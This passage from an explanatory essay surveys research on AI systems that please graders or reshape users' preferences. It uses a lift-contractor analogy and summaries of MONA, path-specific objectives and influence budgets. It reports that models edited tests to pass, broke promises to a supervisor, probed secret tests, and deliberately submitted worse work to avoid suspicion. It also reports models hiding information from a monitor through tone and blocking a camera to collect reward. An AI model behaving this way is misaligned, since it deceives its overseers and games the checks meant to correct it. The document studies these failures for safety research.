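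The method needs two copies of the model. One learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. Both then write programs, and the researchers count how many use comprehensions. If R is that share,

contrastive gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

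A positive gap means that the model follows the grader, and a negative one that it follows users. If it ignores both, the gap is zero. (The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, because a habit that already appears in 95 per cent of programs can rise by only 5 points.)

Making the two preferences conflict solves a problem with earlier attempts. When the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that switched to comprehensions might still have been trying to please the user.

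To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party in every case. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because its scores had moved towards users compared with the original model. Even so, a small gap in the grader's favour does not reliably show that a model is trying to please the grader.

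They then compared models before and after training that might make them more attentive to the grader. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Model | What the grader is set against | Gap before, or early in training | Gap after, or late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Users' preferred coding style | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users' preferred coding style | 0 | 7 |
| OpenAI's o3, unreleased versions | OpenAI leadership's wish for honesty | 16 | 78 |

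Another organisation, Redwood Research, had rewarded the models in the first two rows for passing programming tests, and they had learned to pass by editing the tests. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gap for gpt-oss-120b suggests that it had learned a general tendency to follow the grader, and that Kimi K2.5 had learned a much weaker one.

The third row comes from a task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then can't finish the work without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version had broken its promise almost 87 per cent of the time before it learned from any documents, so their main effect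 was the drop to 9 per cent, which occurred even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, successive versions of o3 also became more likely to follow the grader rather than users. When the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leadership, and did not involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little.

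These versions came from a single training run without safety training, and the tasks were mostly short. A gap near zero is hard to interpret, because a model may learn the documents' claims but fail to recall them while programming. The extra training might also change a copy in other ways, although this would not easily explain why late versions respond so differently from early ones.

The grader in these experiments is an automatic program, separate from the user. If the score were a user's own thumbs-up, the user would also be the grader, and the documents would have to describe a conflict between what she rewards and what she wants. For example, users might rate reassurance highly but later wish they had heard the bad news. Højmark and colleagues did not test this, so we cannot infer from their results how models would treat users whose approval they depend on.

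### Signs that approval no longer tracks help

The clearest sign is a verdict that rises while an independent measure stays flat. In Wen's experiments, approval rose but correctness did not. A judge can look for this by checking a sample of approved answers without a time limit. For the booking assistant, this would mean comparing users' ratings with the airline's records. The judge should also count the requests that users dropped, because a user who changes her mind leaves no failed booking in those records.

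Averages can hide harm to a small group, so the judge should also compare how the model treats different people who make the same request. Williams and colleagues compared pairs of almost identical users, one described as gullible and the other as independent. The model gave harmful advice to the gullible user and sensible advice to the independent one.

Another warning sign is that users change their verdict when they learn how the model influenced them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a model instructed to pursue a harmful hidden aim. Some participants also saw notices identifying its tactics and aim. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards that aim than those of the other participants, and they rated the model as less reliable and less ethical. A judge could compare informed and uninformed users of an ordinary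 assistant in the same way. A small drop in ratings might reflect only the suspicion that any warning creates, so the judge would also need to show some users a warning about an assistant known to be harmless.

Models sometimes visibly take their grader into account. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

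The absence of such signs proves little. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3 per cent, where guessing would score 50, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained model.

Users' ratings often track real help, especially when users can check the result themselves. In Wen's study, student programmers judged about 69 per cent of programs correctly before the model went through RLHF, much better than tossing a coin. Afterwards, they judged 54 per cent correctly. A developer who finds that users' ratings are accurate and then trains a model on them has to check the ratings again, because the training may have changed their accuracy.

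## Writing an objective that takes account of how the gap closed

A contractor scored only on closing the gap will hang mirrors, because that is the cheapest way to close it. To get a better result, the designer can change what the score measures, whose wants it refers to, or which ways of earning it are available.

### Holding the standard fixed

The simplest change is to stop scoring the tenant's state of mind and count only W − 60, the seconds she actually waits beyond the limit she gave at the start. Only faster lifts reduce this, from 30 to zero. With the same charge for cost as before, faster lifts score −10, doing nothing −30, mirrors −31 and persuasion −32. The lifts now rank first, as long as the weight on cost stays below 0.3.

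But the contractor has no reason to cut the wait below 60 seconds. Suppose a smaller motor costs 50 instead of 100 and brings the wait down to exactly 60. It earns −5, so the contractor installs it. The score is then zero, but the tenant still overestimates the wait and has a gap of 30 seconds. An accurate clock in the lobby would end this phantom problem, but it would only add to the contractor's costs.

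The landlord could give the contractor a reason to install the clock by adding the size of the tenant's perception error to the score.

| What happens | W | b | D | Gap | W − 60 | W − 60, plus size of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | +30 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Faster lifts | 30 | +30 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Mirrors | 90 | −30 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Persuasion | 90 | +30 | 120 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
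| Smaller motor | 60 | +30 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Smaller motor and a clock | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mirrors don't count as an improvement under this objective because they change only the direction of the tenant's error. But the landlord now needs her estimate as well as a stopwatch reading, and a contractor could satisfy him by teaching her to recite the right number.

Neither version of the score changes when the tenant has a good reason to want something else. If she changes jobs and uses the lift only to go home, she may be happy with two minutes, yet the contractor will still earn points for a motor she no longer needs. If she starts carrying blood samples to a clinic on the ground floor, she may need the lift within 20 seconds, and a score of zero at 60 seconds will be wrong in the other direction. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with people whose moral judgements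 vary over time, argues that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from deliberation, and may sometimes ignore others. Telling them apart requires knowing why the preference changed, which can't be learned from timing the lift.

### Choosing whose wants count

A designer who lets the standard change has to decide which version of the owner sets it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. The assistant can follow her earlier wants by refusing or her present ones by ordering the food. Rewarding the assistant in training for her later satisfaction is also risky, because it may learn to soothe her worries about her health, which would make her easier to satisfy.

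To study such cases, they add a "cognitive state", θ, to the Markov decision process. It includes anything in the person that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. In the lift example, θ consists of b and D.

If some course of action is the best one according to every θ the person could reach, the designer can simply choose it. Otherwise the designer must decide whose evaluation applies at each step t. If r_t(θ) is the reward that someone in state θ would give to step t, and there are H steps, three natural choices are

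initial self: r₀(θ₀) + r₁(θ₀) + … + r_{H−1}(θ₀)

current self: r₀(θ₀) + r₁(θ₁) + … + r_{H−1}(θ_{H−1})

final self: r₀(θ_H) + r₁(θ_H) + … + r_{H−1}(θ_H).

In the lift example, we can compare the gap the tenant finds at the end with the gap she would find if she still had her original b and D.

| What happens | Gap judged by her initial self | Gap judged by her final self |
|---|---|---|
| Faster lifts | 0 | 0 |
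| Mirrors | 60 | 0 |
| Persuasion | 60 | 0 |
| Smaller motor and a clock | 30 | 0 |

Scoring the result by the tenant's initial perception and desires rules out mirrors and persuasion, but it also preserves her mistakes. She used to overestimate the wait, so the score still counts a 60-second wait as 90 seconds, even after she has used the clock to correct her estimate.

Carroll and colleagues call the general danger "reward lock-in". If a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie approves of while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, and he then recovers by chance, the policy that best satisfies his initial preferences is to convert him back. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, since by then he may be asking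 to stay as he is.

Judging outcomes by a person's initial wants can still lead an AI to change those wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. Judged by his initial wants, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every later step at −10.

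Relying on the final self has the opposite weakness. Every row in the last column of the table is zero, so the designer is scoring the gap again. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, in which people rate an answer only after the model has had a chance to persuade them.

Judging each moment by what the person wants at that moment can still reward a system for changing those wants, because a lasting gain can outweigh a temporary loss. Recommendation systems scored on clicks roughly use this current-self objective, which seems like a compromise because the person living through each moment judges it. Suppose the landlord's letters about patience annoy the tenant so much that her gap is 80 seconds instead of 60 for a month, after which she gives in and it falls to zero. If we add up the monthly gaps, persuasion does worse than doing nothing over one month (80 against 60) and better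 over two (80 against 120). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases, in which one action permanently switches a person from one set of wants to another. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than any available without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will make the switch.

They compare five other notions of alignment. Several refer to what would happen if the system did nothing.

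| Notion | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Judges each step by the wants the owner would have had by then without the system | Gives no credit for helping her wants improve on that course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained current self | Uses her current wants, but only allows actions under which they develop as they would have without the system | Often allows nothing except inaction |
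| Myopic | Considers only the next step | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | Uses one set of wants that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose wrongly, and satisfying those wants can still change them |
| Unambiguous desirability | Requires every version of the owner to rate the result at least as highly as inaction | One objection is enough to block an action |

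Even the new motor would probably break the constraint in the second row, because a tenant who gets used to 30-second lifts is likely to become less patient, and the constraint forbids changing what she wants.

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last notion themselves, and it handles the simple lift example well. There are three versions of the tenant to consult: as she was at the start, as the mirrors would make her, and as persuasion would make her. Faster lifts take 60 seconds off the gap for the first version and change nothing for the other two, who have no gap, so no version objects. Mirrors and persuasion don't shorten the actual wait, so no version would rate them above doing nothing. The rule prefers an option that at least one version likes better, so it selects faster lifts. But if the landlord raises the rent to pay for the motor, the two contented versions would pay more for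 no benefit, and they veto the change. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to leave him alone.

All of this assumes that the designer knows every θ and how each action would change it, so better measurement, such as better questionnaires, would not remove the failures. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either settle for a system that often does nothing or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

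### Taking away the reward for influence

A designer can try to make sure that the contractor gains nothing by changing what the tenant wants, rather than decide what the tenant ought to want. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), takes this approach. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their objective credits an action only for effects on the result that don't pass through the delicate part.

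To calculate this, the designer chooses a default action and works out what the delicate part would have been under it. The score then combines the world as the chosen action leaves it with the mind as the default would have left it. If the tenant's b and D are delicate and the default is to do nothing,

score = W after the action + b after the default − D after the default.

Faster lifts score 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. Mirrors and persuasion both score 90 + 30 − 60 = 60, the same as doing nothing, so the contractor has no reason to spend anything on them.

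The easiest way to estimate the default is to freeze b and D at their present values. But if the tenant would have grown ten seconds more patient over the year anyway, the designer can get a more accurate estimate by using a rule for how standards usually drift, or by simulating what would happen under some trusted policy. D would then be 70 instead of 60, and the contractor would have to bring the wait down only to 40 seconds.

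Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the effect with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if he were still on the path, so it takes the long way. If he has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short way, because the path is now clear by default. In the same way, a contractor whose tenant has become more patient for her own reasons can stop work earlier.

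But an agent with no reason to influence someone may still do so by accident. The contractor might fit polished steel doors because they are cheaper than painted ones, and the tenants would still get their mirrors. The method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. They tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Some drift remained, but even random recommendations caused some, because any recommendation changes the user in this simulation.

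To calculate the score, the designer must also have a measurement of W, some knowledge of what the tenant perceives and wants, and a causal model of how each affects the others. Except over a single step, experiments alone generally can't measure the required effect, because nobody can observe the lifts as the contractor left them together with the mind the tenant would have had if the contractor had stayed at home. An accurate simulation can combine the two.

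Finally, the method removes the reward for good influence as well as bad. If pupils' beliefs are delicate, a tutoring program gains nothing by teaching, and the contractor gains nothing from an accurate clock. The landlord could declare only D delicate and let changes in b count, but then the contractor would earn points for the mirrors as well as the clock.

### Putting influence on a budget

A designer who wants to allow some influence can set a limit on it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, proposed such a limit as part of a framework in which a system tries to improve a person's well-being subject to constraints on how it may change her. They compare what the person would want under the system's policy with what she would want under a baseline policy. If Δ_t is the distance between the two at step t, the system must satisfy

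Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δ_t ≤ δ at every step,

where B is the total budget and δ is the step limit.

Suppose that in the baseline the landlord does nothing and the tenant goes on accepting 60 seconds. Let the step limit δ be 10 seconds and the budget B be 60 over the twelve months of the contract. Persuading her to accept two minutes makes Δ 60, which exceeds the step limit. Persuading her to accept 65 seconds in the first month, and no more after that, makes Δ 5 in each of the twelve months, which uses the whole budget. The contractor must close the other 55 seconds of the gap another way.

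Kanwal and Tran intend the step limit to control how fast wants change, but Δ_t measures how far wants have moved from the baseline. If the contractor in this example moves her standard by one second a month, he breaks the 10-second limit in the eleventh month, although he never moved it quickly. A limit on speed would have to apply to the change in Δ from one month to the next.

The formula also compares the average outcome under each policy. A campaign that is equally likely to make the tenant 30 seconds more patient or 30 seconds less patient leaves her expected standard at 60, so it uses none of the budget. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would fix this.

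Mirrors need a separate rule because they change what the tenant perceives, not what she wants. Kanwal and Tran add a limit that forbids increasing the expected factual error in any belief that shapes a person's preferences. But the mirrors leave the size of the tenant's error at 30 seconds, so they comply with both limits. If the system's estimate of her well-being depends on whether she complains, mirrors are again the cheapest way to raise it. The limit on error would prohibit mirrors for a tenant who had judged the wait correctly to begin with.

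The result depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational program it might be a human tutor. The program could then change a pupil as much as a tutor would without using any of its budget. The landlord could likewise use an honest engineer as his baseline. If the engineer's explanation would lead the tenant to accept 90 seconds, the contractor may bring her to 90 without using any of the budget, but the formula doesn't record whether he explains or threatens her. If the baseline is inaction, an honest explanation uses as much of the budget as a threat that moves her equally far. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that inaction is also a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, because the budget would limit how much treatment could help.

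The paper presents the framework as a sketch and reports no experiments. The designer still has to choose the baseline, both limits and the measure of distance, and estimate wants that nobody can observe directly. The framework also requires that the person not regret the outcome when judging by her final wants, but this requirement gives little protection to a tenant whose wants the landlord has already changed.

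### Approving steps instead of results

All the scores so far depend in some way on the outcome. The landlord could instead have somebody judge each of the contractor's steps as he takes it, and pay the contractor based only on those judgements.

Suppose the contractor spends six months slowing the lifts until the tenant gets used to the longer wait, and then restores their old speed. The tenant perceives the same two-minute wait as before, but now she is relieved, and there is no gap between what she perceives and what she wants. A contractor paid according to the final gap profits from this plan. If an overseer instead pays for each step according to how useful she expects it to be, the contractor earns nothing for slowing the lifts, and no later payment makes up for it.

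Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method for AI systems. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

reward now + expected later rewards.

With MONA, it maximizes

reward now + the overseer's approval,

where approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps seem sensible to the overseer. She doesn't have to recognise a trick. She only has to see no merit in its opening move.

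They tested the method in three settings, using the same rewards for MONA and for ordinary training.

In a programming task, a language model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned points for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that almost any code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the reward was lower and the programs were better.

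In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that never named the nationality but conveyed it through its tone. Its summary was favourable for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but for an English teacher with the same figures it stressed how little money was left over. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

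The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and collect a reward for pushing in both. Agents that planned only one step ahead, guided by approval, pushed in a single box, while agents that planned further ahead blocked the camera.

Approval protects against such plans only if the overseer gives it without waiting for the results. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on what a fixed copy of the decision-making model did with each summary. The trained model soon learned again to convey the nationality without the monitor detecting it, because the copy responded to the tone. A landlord who approves of mirrors once the complaints have stopped makes the same mistake.

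Automating the overseer is also hard. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid with the boxes. In the original researchers' data, an ordinarily trained neural network cheated by blocking the camera 91.5 per cent of the time, while one trained with perfect approval never did and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced perfect approval with programs that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent so poor at pushing boxes has had little opportunity to cheat.

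For the lift, approval doesn't require measuring W, b or D once the work has begun, but the overseer must be able to predict what each step will do. If she expects faster lifts to save 60 seconds and mirrors to save none, she can reward them accordingly. She can also reward an accurate clock or an honest explanation, which a path-specific objective cannot do if the tenant's whole mind is delicate. But the landlord gives up good ideas that she doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues mention a famous move in the board game Go, made by the program AlphaGo, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn it. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

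Approval does not help against a trick that takes only one step. The contractor can tell the overseer that mirrors shorten the wait, and if she believes him, he gets paid. An assistant that flatters its user in a single answer is also using a one-step trick, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA can't solve this. If the tenant is her own overseer, she may approve of the mirrors as soon as she sees them.

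The table shows how each kind of objective treats each way of closing the gap. "Correction" means an accurate clock, and "explanation" means an engineer's honest account of why the lift is slow.

| Objective | Faster lifts | Mirrors | Pressure to accept two minutes | Correction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final gap, or final self | Earn points | Earn points | Earns points | Earns points if it narrows the gap | Earns points if she then accepts more |
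| Actual wait against 60 seconds | Earn points | Earn nothing | Earns nothing | Earns nothing | Earns nothing |
| The same, plus perception error | Earn points | Earn nothing if the error only changes direction | Earns nothing | Earns points | Earns nothing unless it corrects her estimate |
| Initial self | Earn points | Earn nothing | Earns nothing | Earns nothing | Earns nothing |
| Path-specific, with b and D delicate | Earn points | Earn nothing, but may be a side effect | Earns nothing, but may be a side effect | Earns nothing | Earns nothing |
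| Influence budget with a limit on error | Earn points | Can earn points if the error does not grow | Can earn points up to the limit | Can earn points | Can earn points up to the limit |
| Approval of steps | Earn points if the overseer sees the benefit | Earn points if she approves of them or is fooled | Earns points if she approves of it or is fooled | Earns points if she sees the benefit | Earns points if she sees the benefit |
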